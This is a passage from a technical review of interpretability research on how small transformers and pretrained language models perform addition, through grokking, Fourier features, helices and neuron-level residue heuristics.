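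Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) later trained a bilingual version of the network, in which two sets of number tokens describe the same arithmetic. They analysed 100 such networks, some of which also learned to subtract or to pick the larger number. In every one, removing the Fourier directions cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points.

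### How the procedure replaces the memorized answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they tracked how much it had relied on them throughout training with two measures. The first is the loss when only those frequencies remain in the logits, which falls as the general procedure improves. The second is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, which indicates how well the network can still answer from memory.

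Training fell into three phases:

- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learned the training sums without using the five frequencies. Removing them did little harm.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Accuracy hardly changed on either set of sums, but the network increasingly depended on the five frequencies, even for sums it had already memorized.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The network shed what remained of the memorized solution, and accuracy on new sums shot up.

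Accuracy therefore jumped after the general procedure had largely formed. Before the jump, the memorized solution still added wrong signals on unfamiliar sums.

Weight decay pushed the network to switch. This common training technique shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorizing takes more weight for every extra sum, while rotation takes the same amount however many sums there are. With enough training sums, rotation needs less weight to get them all right. Their other runs fit this explanation. Without weight decay the network never generalized. With 10% or 20% of the sums it was still memorizing after 40,000 epochs, with 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalized straight away. Barez and colleagues describe further support from Varma and colleagues, who used the idea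 of competing solutions to predict "ungrokking" and then observed it. In ungrokking, a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing if training continues on too few examples.

How much the early solution resembles a table is less certain. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network without attention, trained on 75% of the sums modulo 23. They found that it memorized with a messy version of the same code, in which each neuron mixed several frequencies, and that weight decay then removed all but the strongest frequency in each neuron. In that network, grokking looks more like tidying up than like replacing one mechanism with another. Nanda and colleagues' network differs in that removing the five frequencies did little harm in the first phase. In both cases the early solution behaved much like a table, since it was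 right on the training sums and nearly useless on the rest. (He and colleagues' network also got 5 + 3 right if it had seen 3 + 5, because its design ignores the order of the numbers.)

A separate question is why training produces sines and cosines. According to He and colleagues, every neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, which grow in parallel. The frequency that starts strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves grows fastest and takes over the neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses assume from the start that Fourier features are the right way to describe the weights, and tries instead to derive the features from statistics of the training data.

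### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the procedure described above "the Clock" and reported that a small change to the network produces a different procedure. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed, using addition modulo 59. With fixed weights, the heads can add the two number vectors but not multiply them, which the Clock requires.

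The altered network still placed the numbers on circles, but then it averaged the two points. On an ordinary clock face, the average of 2 and 4 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 3. So does the average of 1 and 5. The average of 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All these pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and all their averages lie on the line from 3 to 9. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the average is on. The lines cut the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza. In symbols, the average has the coordinates

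½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The angle is now half of what the network needs. Neurons can double it with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and a pair of simple neurons can produce an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running through all possible inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains it as a numerical integration, in which each neuron contributes a small slice of an integral. The resulting score for a candidate c is

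|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is zero if they lie directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the averages of 1 and 7, of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9 all fall on the centre, although the sums are different. The network again makes up for this by using several circles. The altered network got 33% of the sums right with only one circle left, 91% with three, and 100% with all six. The standard network needed only three to reach 100%.

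Zhong and colleagues saw a sharp change from Pizza to Clock when they varied how much of the learned attention a network could use, but they also found many networks that fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly had number vectors that formed clean circles, and among deeper ones the figure was about 6% to 12%. The test for a clean circle was strict, so the others may still have used less tidy periodic features, but Zhong and colleagues left them for later study. The result qualifies Nanda and colleagues' claim that, of the networks they trained with weight decay, all those that generalized used some variant of their algorithm.

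He and colleagues give a reason to count the Pizza as an algorithm even though its doubling step is approximate. The neurons in their network have a similar weakness when a and b are far apart, and each neuron's output contains errors that depend on its own wave. If the neurons cover all frequencies and their waves are evenly shifted, almost all these errors cancel. The researchers proved that, under these idealized conditions, the summed score always has its highest peak at a + b and two lower ones at 2a and 2b, even though no single neuron can reliably find the right answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, 8 would score highest, and 6 and 10 somewhat lower.

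### Remainders that only roughly repeat

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure, which it relates to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, the remainders for those smaller numbers determine the answer. For example, 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the sum to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 90, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the sum is 10.

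The theorem offers no such shortcut for 113 or 59, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version of it. If a neuron follows a wave with 11 full cycles and the modulus is 66, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. If the modulus is 67, the wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron's responses to 0, 6, 12 and 18 are similar but gradually diverge. They call such a group of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these groups, and the sum over frequencies picks out the number that fits them all.

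In the table for 55 + 71, the wave at k = 14 repeats about every 8 numbers, so 13, 21 and 29 all score close to 1. That frequency gives roughly the remainder modulo 8. The other frequencies have different periods and rule out 21 and 29.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number that trained networks used grew the same way across moduli of very different sizes. When the modulus was 66, the networks also tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly, as expected if they were using remainders. In networks with up to four layers, the researchers could often replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy.

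The unifying description is loose. A wave is positive over half its cycle, so a neuron can be active for about half of all numbers, which is much less specific than detecting a remainder. McCracken and colleagues accept that the procedure is a template that networks can carry out in different ways, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. On that reading, networks could differ in the details, as Zhong and colleagues argue, and still share the strategy that McCracken and colleagues describe.

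A follow-up by the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), compared hundreds of trained networks and found that those with standard and with fixed attention form nearly the same shapes in their first layer of neurons. Both produce the disc of averaged points that was supposed to distinguish the Pizza, and so does a "Clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. This contradicts part of the account by Nanda and colleagues, who found heads that multiply. Both groups find numbers on circles at the start and logits that peak at the correct sum at the end, so the dispute is about the middle of the computation.

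### One addition circuit for numbers and variables

A procedure is more useful than a table if other parts of a network can pass it inputs from different sources. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested this with problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", again modulo 59. They trained a small two-layer transformer on sums of two numbers, of a number and a variable, and of two variables. They left about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was left out, c + 3 with c = 1 was too.

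The network got 99.4% of the problems with left-out pairs right. It also got 99.6% right when the first variable in a sum had never come first during training. For example, the training data might have included 14 + b but not b + 14.

The first attention layer labels each number with the name of its variable. The second finds the numbers needed for the sum and brings them to the final position, where a single feed-forward layer adds them. That layer receives almost the same input whether the problem contains the numbers themselves or variables that stand for them, and its neurons follow the familiar waves. Exoo and colleagues cut this addition circuit out of the network and gave it all 3,481 pairs of numbers directly. It added all but two of them correctly, an accuracy of 99.94%.

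The order of learning also suggests that addition is a separate component. The network learned to add plain numbers in roughly the first 5,000 steps, then learned to look up variables quite suddenly, and only much later corrected its errors with one variable in an unfamiliar position. Exoo and colleagues analysed one training run in depth and had removed a feed-forward layer that the task didn't need, so it is unclear how often addition is this separate in larger networks.

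### Do special conditions explain the result?

These networks differ greatly from language models. They learned one task, or a few closely related ones, from a small set of examples repeated thousands of times, with weight decay that the researchers had chosen. If the algorithm appears only under such conditions, the finding may not generalize to other networks.

Some of the conditions matter less than they seem to. The delay requires repeating a limited set of examples, but networks can learn the algorithm without the delay. Those that Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the sums generalized at once and still used rotation. Grokking isn't limited to transformers, though some researchers had suspected it was. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that later studies found it in other kinds of network, and Barez and colleagues report that it also occurs outside algorithmic tasks.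 Networks don't need to be trained on a single task either. Those of Riemenschneider and Frank and of Exoo and colleagues had other things to learn and still added with waves.

A more serious restriction is that the networks need some pressure towards simpler solutions. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, both worked, but a penalty favouring fewer non-zero weights did not. Networks trained with dropout also had much less tidy frequencies. The clean set of five frequencies therefore depends partly on the training method, even if the use of periodic features does not.

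The work shows that gradient training, the ordinary process of adjusting weights to reduce error, can replace a memorized table with a general procedure over a finite domain. Nobody wrote the trigonometry into the network, yet it learned a method that answers about 9,000 sums that were not in its training data. Beckmann and Queloz see this kind of change as a step towards "principled understanding", though one can still ask whether a method limited to 12,769 sums differs meaningfully from a table.

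None of this shows that language models add by rotation. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a change of mechanism during Pythia's training and didn't find one. Ordinary addition also requires telling apart numbers that are equal in modular addition. On a circle of 113 steps, 13 and 126 are the same point, so a language model that used such a circle for ordinary sums would need some further way to distinguish them.

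## The algorithm account in pretrained models: numbers as periodic features

Researchers have found periodic features in how many language models represent numbers, although these models encounter sums scattered through text on other subjects. The small networks' task wrapped around, which made circles a natural way to represent numbers, but ordinary addition doesn't. Showing that language models use their periodic features to add is harder than finding the features, and the best evidence that they do comes from sums of numbers below 100.

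### Slow waves for size, fast waves for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, which studied GPT-2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. Their main findings therefore come from a model with extra training on addition.

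The logit lens gives the model's best guess at every layer. Between layers 20 and 30 the guess was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers refined it. For 15 + 93 = 108, some layers raised the logits of all numbers near 108, while others raised the logits of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The feed-forward part of layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers.

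Both kinds of contribution can be written as waves over the possible answers from 0 to 520. A slow wave with a period of 520 has a single broad peak, so it can indicate the answer's rough size but hardly separates 108 from 109. A fast wave with a period of 2 separates them fully but has the same value at 108 and 308. In this example, the five strongest waves together were enough to identify 108.

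Zhou and colleagues then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the layers' outputs. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model made the expected kinds of errors. Without slow waves in the feed-forward layers, it missed by multiples of 10, so it still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. The feed-forward layers seem to supply the size of the answer, and attention seems to supply most of the information about remainders. The feed-forward layers must also supply some information about remainders, since removing fast waves from both did much more damage than removing them from attention alone.

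The fast waves came from pretraining. GPT-2-XL developed none when trained on the same questions from random starting weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were usually off by 1 or 2. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 54%. Given the pretrained model's token embeddings, which were kept fixed, the smaller model reached 100% with each of five random initializations. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the periodic features, however, because it transferred the whole embeddings.

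Zhou and colleagues also studied two models that had not been fine-tuned, GPT-J and Phi-2, giving them four worked examples in each prompt. Both showed similar waves, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. The errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals are not public, were all multiples of 10. Such errors are weak evidence of periodic features, because a schoolchild who makes a mistake in the tens column is also off by a multiple of 10.

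### Numbers on a helix

A stronger case needs interventions on models not fine-tuned for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made such a case for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia did far better here than in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used larger numbers and prompts without instructions.

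After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for numbers had strong periodic components, and also a component that grew steadily with the number. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for a line combined with several circles:

helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

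B(a) consists of nine numbers, and C is a fitted matrix that turns them into a vector in the residual stream. One of the nine, sin(2πa/2), is always zero when a is a whole number. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the data. The researchers chose the period 100 partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

To add two numbers in this code, a network has to add their positions on the line and their angles on each circle. For 47 + 38:

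| Part of the helix | 47 | 38 | Sum | What the sum indicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 47 | 38 | 85 | Size |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | Ends in 85 |

The line represents a number's size, which the circles of modular addition do not. For example, 30 and 130 have the same angle on all four circles but are far apart on the line.

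Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles as well as a line because circles protect against imprecision. In principle, the line alone would be enough. But when they fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, even though the fit was very close (R² = 0.997). GPT-J itself got more than 80% of these sums right. Neighbouring numbers are far apart on a circle with a short period, so small errors do less harm.

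### Testing the helix inside GPT-J

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched vectors from their own formula into the model. Suppose the model is working on 12 + 38. They replace its state at the first number with the formula's vector for 47 and measure how much the logit of 85 rises. If the formula omits something the model uses, the logit will rise less than it does with the model's real state for 47.

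At the best layer, the real state raised the logit by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. The first nine principal components of the real states, the directions in which those states vary most, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine powers of a raised it by 3.09. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, but this is weak evidence about the line's importance, because the circle with period 100 already distinguishes every number from 0 to 99, and only sums can exceed 99.

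Two controls make it unlikely that the formula is so flexible it would fit anything. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%. Removing the helix directions from the model's state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered from 0. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine these into the helix for a + b. Layers 19 to 27 use this new helix to raise the logit of the answer.

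The main evidence for the middle step is that a helix for a + b describes the state at the last position well. At some layers, the helix restored the right answer better with nine parameters than 27 principal components did. This comparison somewhat favors the helix, because the researchers fitted it using the sum itself, while principal components capture whatever varies most, relevant or not. The polynomial is a fairer comparison because it is also a function of the number, but the researchers report that comparison for a and not for a + b.

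Evidence from both layer outputs and neurons suggests that GPT-J's layers change function at layer 19. The outputs of layers 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix for a + b and affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the resemblance weakens and the outputs act more directly on the logits. Just 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the model's total, were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the rest were held at their average activity. The inputs to these neurons follow waves in a, b and a + b, with a and b more important before layer 19 and a + b more important after it. With fitted waves in place of the real inputs, the model kept about three quarters of the performance that these neurons provide.

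Unlike the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, then, GPT-J does most of the addition in its feed-forward layers, on the fast circles as well as the slow one, and uses its attention heads mainly to move information.

### The missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark say that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate its key step, multiplying sines and cosines as the trigonometric identities require. They suspect that the feed-forward layers do this. They found helices for a and b as inputs and a helix for a + b as the output. The Pizza procedure, which averages two points and doubles the angle, could have the same inputs and outputs. Their results are therefore good evidence for a rotation-like procedure, but not for the Clock in particular.

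The case is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. A helix fits its representations of individual numbers well, but fits its representation of the sum at the last position less closely than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's neurons, which multiply two inputs, allow other methods. In a blog post also called *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni says language models probably combine several algorithms.

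Feucht and colleagues could change Llama's answers by resetting the angles on its circles, which is some causal evidence that the model uses them. They had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests that other features also affect the answer.

### Periodic features that are no use for arithmetic

Part of this evidence calls for caution, because a periodic peak in a model's number vectors might reflect only how common different numbers are. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later looked for periodic components in the number vectors of many systems, including transformers, other kinds of language model, and older methods that only assign a vector to each word. All of them had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. So did a simple count of how often each number occurs in a body of text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

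Arithmetic requires something stronger, that numbers with the same remainder lie together so that later layers can easily read the remainder off. Fu and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, scored from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). They trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. On the last digit of a number, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored about 0, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

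They also proved that a peak is necessary for such a probe to succeed but not sufficient. Their proof uses numbers on a line, with the position

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

For the numbers from 0 to 999 with A = 5, setting B = 0.03 puts every number that ends in 7 between 35 and 38, and no other numbers fall in that range. With B = 60, the numbers run in order, with a wider gap after every ten numbers. Those that end in 7 are spread along the whole line, and no linear classifier can get more than 10.9% of last digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet the period-10 signal is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on A.

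Several conditions decide which of these arrangements a network learns:

- **Data.** When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only how common each number was, the peaks survived but the transformer's score fell to chance. When they moved whole runs of numbers into unrelated texts, it fell from 85 to 29.
- **Architecture.** Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to a running vector as in a transformer, raised its score from about 0 to 39.
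- **Optimizer.** The same transformer scored 85 with one common method of adjusting the weights and 72 with another.
- **Tokenizer.** Networks trained only on addition learned nearly perfect codes for remainders when numbers were up to nine digits long and each token held three digits. When every number fitted into one token, their scores stayed near chance.

The tokenizer's effect helps explain earlier results. If a network writes a long sum in blocks of three digits, each block wraps round at 1,000, so 700 + 600 leaves 300 and a carry. The task then includes modular addition, like the tasks given to the small networks. A sum that fits into one token never wraps round, which may be why Zhou and colleagues found no fast waves in the models they trained from scratch.

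None of this refutes the helix. Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and ranging from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. In all eight, the probes identified remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. But the argument that models use these remainders to add has to rest on interventions such as those of Kantamneni and Tegmark, and similar interventions in a newer model gave a different result.

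### A shared code for numbers that is mostly not periodic

Juan and colleagues studied the newer model, Gemma 4 12B, which can read an arithmetic problem as text or from a picture. They asked whether it represents the result the same way in both cases. They tested addition and subtraction with numbers and results from 0 to 99. For each combination of format and operation, they searched the residual stream at a late layer for 22 directions along which swapping the state between two problems also swapped the answers.

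The directions for text and pictures were different. When the researchers used directions from one format in the other, keeping the operation the same, they recovered 53% of the effect. Rotating and rescaling the changes first raised this to 91%. The numbers are therefore arranged in much the same way in both formats, apart from rotation and scale. Within one format, using directions from addition for subtraction, or the reverse, recovered 77% of the effect without any rotation. The researchers found the same kind of shared arrangement in a second model, Ministral 3 14B.

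We would expect a common map if a model represents the result itself, independently of how the problem looks. But the map need not consist of circles. Juan and colleagues ranked the directions by how closely they matched Fourier features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 most periodic directions recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the 11 most periodic recovered about 23% and the other 11 about 7%, and only the two sets together gave the full effect. Directly resetting the angles produced the intended answer in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, and trying other layers in Gemma didn't help.

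Periodic structure is still visible in Gemma, so Juan and colleagues call it "a signature, not a causal basis". The difference may arise because Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, whereas Llama writes up to three digits at once. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether that is the reason.

### Which sums the evidence covers

Nikankin and colleagues object that Fourier features explain only part of how models do arithmetic. The objection is fairly weak for two-digit addition in GPT-J, because the helix reproduces most of the effect of the model's own number representation. It is much stronger for larger numbers and other operations.

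This evidence covers a narrow range of numbers. GPT-J's linear component jumps at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. They tested 10,000 pairs, only 11% of those that can be made from the numbers 0 to 300, the range Nikankin and colleagues mostly used. Zhou and colleagues went up to 260, but they ran their ablations on a fine-tuned model.

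Kantamneni and Tegmark also patched the helix for a into GPT-J on five tasks involving other operations, again with numbers below 100. The table shows the largest rise in the logit of the right answer.

| Task | Model's own state | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
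| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For subtraction, the helix does almost as well as the real state. It does no better than the polynomial for division and only slightly better for multiplication, so the model must use information about the number that the helix leaves out. These tests examine only how GPT-J represents a, and don't show that it subtracts or divides by rotation.

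There is even less evidence on multiplying two numbers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on products up to 10,000 and saw periodic waves in its logits, but the model got only 75% of the problems right, and they report no ablations for this task. In Gemma, Juan and colleagues found that control over a product is spread across more layers than control over a sum, and changes from layer to layer.

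Long numbers may need a different description. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model's final states clustered by the digit it was about to write and, within each cluster, by the carry from the column to the right.

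## The case that both accounts describe one mechanism

Suppose a neuron is active whenever a sum is even. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a residue heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its activity as a wave with period 2. Both descriptions would be correct, because a wave with period 2 has one value on all even numbers and another on all odd ones. This suggests that the heuristics and the circles may be one mechanism, which looks like a collection of rules when researchers study neurons one at a time and like rotation when they study the same neurons together.

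### Writing a rule as waves

Let R(n) be 1 if a whole number n leaves the remainder r when divided by T, and 0 if it doesn't. This is a residue heuristic in its purest form, and it equals the average of T waves:

R(n) = (1/T) Σₖ cos(2πk(n − r)/T), with k running from 0 to T − 1

If n leaves remainder r when divided by T, every cosine is 1, so their average is 1. For any other n, the T angles are evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. With T = 2 and r = 0, the formula becomes ½ + ½ cos(πn), so the test for an even sum is a single wave plus a constant.

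A rule about the last digit has T = 10. Some of its ten waves coincide on whole numbers, which leaves a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Researchers keep finding three of these periods, 2, 5 and 10, in language models, and those three are enough to pick out a digit. The table shows the sum of these three waves for candidates at various distances from the correct last digit.

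| Distance from the correct digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Period 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Period 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
| Total | 3.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −2.12 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

A neuron that received this total, subtracted 0.5 and turned negative values into zero would be active for one last digit only. Anyone who mapped its activity would call it a heuristic. (Periods 2 and 5 could do the job without the third, since an odd number that is divisible by 5 must end in 5. This is an exact case of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which McCracken and colleagues used to relate waves to remainders in small networks.)

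The translation also works in reverse, because a wave with period T is a weighted set of T residue rules. But this proves little, because enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a finite range of numbers, including a lookup table. The third position is only meaningful if a few waves are enough and if the neurons that look like rules also build the circles. The best evidence on both points comes from calendar questions.

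### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, along with ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The model represents months on a circle but doesn't find the answer by moving round it. Its mistakes are one sign of this, because on a circle the step from December to January is no harder than any other. The model got every question about months and hours right when the answer fell within the same year or day, as in "three months after June". When the count ran past the end, as in "three months after November", its accuracy was 55% for months and 61% for hours.

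To find where the model combines the two inputs, the researchers searched the residual stream for small sets of directions, 8 to 16 out of 4,096, that carry one input. If a set carries the starting month, copying the model's state along those directions from one prompt to another should change only the starting month. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, these swaps changed the starting point or the offset as intended in 93% to 99% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. Immediately after it, the researchers could no longer change the inputs cleanly, but they could change the answer. Ordinary addition showed the same shift at the same place, but its inputs were harder to separate and the swaps worked only about 60% of the time.

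If one mechanism handles all these tasks, its output on one task should work in the others. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February". On the month questions, such copying produced the expected answer about as often as the model normally gets them right. Across the three calendar and clock tasks, the rate was at least 40%.

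In the reverse transplant, copying the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never the name of a month. Such transplants produced the original question's sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but transplants from those questions produced 3 and 15 respectively. So at layer 18 the model holds a sum that it has not yet reduced to a number from 1 to 12. This is true even for many questions it gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October". Transplants from these questions produced the correct sum, 30 in this example, 63% of the time. Many of the model's errors must therefore arise later, when it converts the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it does the conversion.

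Weekdays fit less well. Transplants from weekday questions gave numbers four too high, as if Monday were day 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as day 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Twenty-eight neurons and six periods

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that write the sum. For each neuron in layer 18, they calculated how much of its output vector lies along the directions that carry the answer. Few neurons scored high, and a cut-off chosen by eye left 28 for addition, or 0.2% of the layer. All but one of the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays and hours were among those 28.

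The table shows accuracy with these neurons switched off, and with all the other neurons in the layer switched off instead. The calendar and clock questions here use offsets of at most one cycle (7 days, 12 months or 24 hours).

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
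| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the drop from 95% to 86% on sums comes from pairs of large numbers, so the cut-off has probably excluded some neurons that help with size.

The activity of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron's output vector lies mainly in the plane of the circle with the same period. Feucht and colleagues found those circles separately, by training probes on ordinary sums, and used them to change the model's answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, resetting the angles to those of 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes worked well on average but failed on some prompts, including "three months after January".

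A single neuron in this group looks much like a heuristic. Neurons in Llama multiply two readings of the residual stream, and in about 17 of the 28, one reading depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the offset. In neuron 8887, the first reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both are residue rules, and together they pick out cases such as 15:00 plus six hours, where the sum must also leave a remainder of 1.

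Together, the neurons for each period compute an angle. Each neuron's output vector is an arrow on the circle for its period, and its activation scales or reverses that arrow. For "four hours after 18:00", where the sum is 22, the arrows of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow at roughly 144°, the position of every number that leaves 2 when divided by 5. The other groups do the same on their own circles, where 22 lies at 0° for period 2, 72° for period 10 and 36° for period 20. These four angles also fit 2, 42 and so on, so the model needs waves with longer periods or some other information about size to identify 22.

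Two neurons handle period 2, which distinguishes even numbers from odd ones. One is active when one addend is even and the other is odd, and the second is active only when both are even. Switching both neurons off moved probability from the right answer to the numbers immediately above and below it, which have the opposite parity.

This is close to what the third position predicts, except that the second parity neuron is not simply an "even sum" neuron, because it stays inactive when both numbers are odd. Its rule is narrower than the wave it contributes to. The clean wave appears only when several such neurons act together, so the two descriptions apply to the same neurons at different levels. The grouping also counts against calling the mechanism an unordered bag, because the neurons' output vectors point in different directions around a shared circle, and each neuron's activity matches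 its direction.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a different method and found a similar division of labour in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron often has several unrelated functions, so instead of examining neurons directly, they trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers could then trace which features activate which others on a given prompt.

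For "36 + 59", the trace splits into two main paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. On the other path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path is column addition, the method Claude described when the researchers asked.

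Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path "lookup table" features because they connect a property of the two inputs with a property of the output. A network of ordinary neurons has to detect combinations of inputs before it can identify a sum, because each neuron adds up its inputs before applying its nonlinear function. If a neuron receives one contribution from each number and is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the same contributions must also make it active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it can't respond only when the sum is 5. This restriction doesn't apply to neurons that multiply two readings, as Llama's do.

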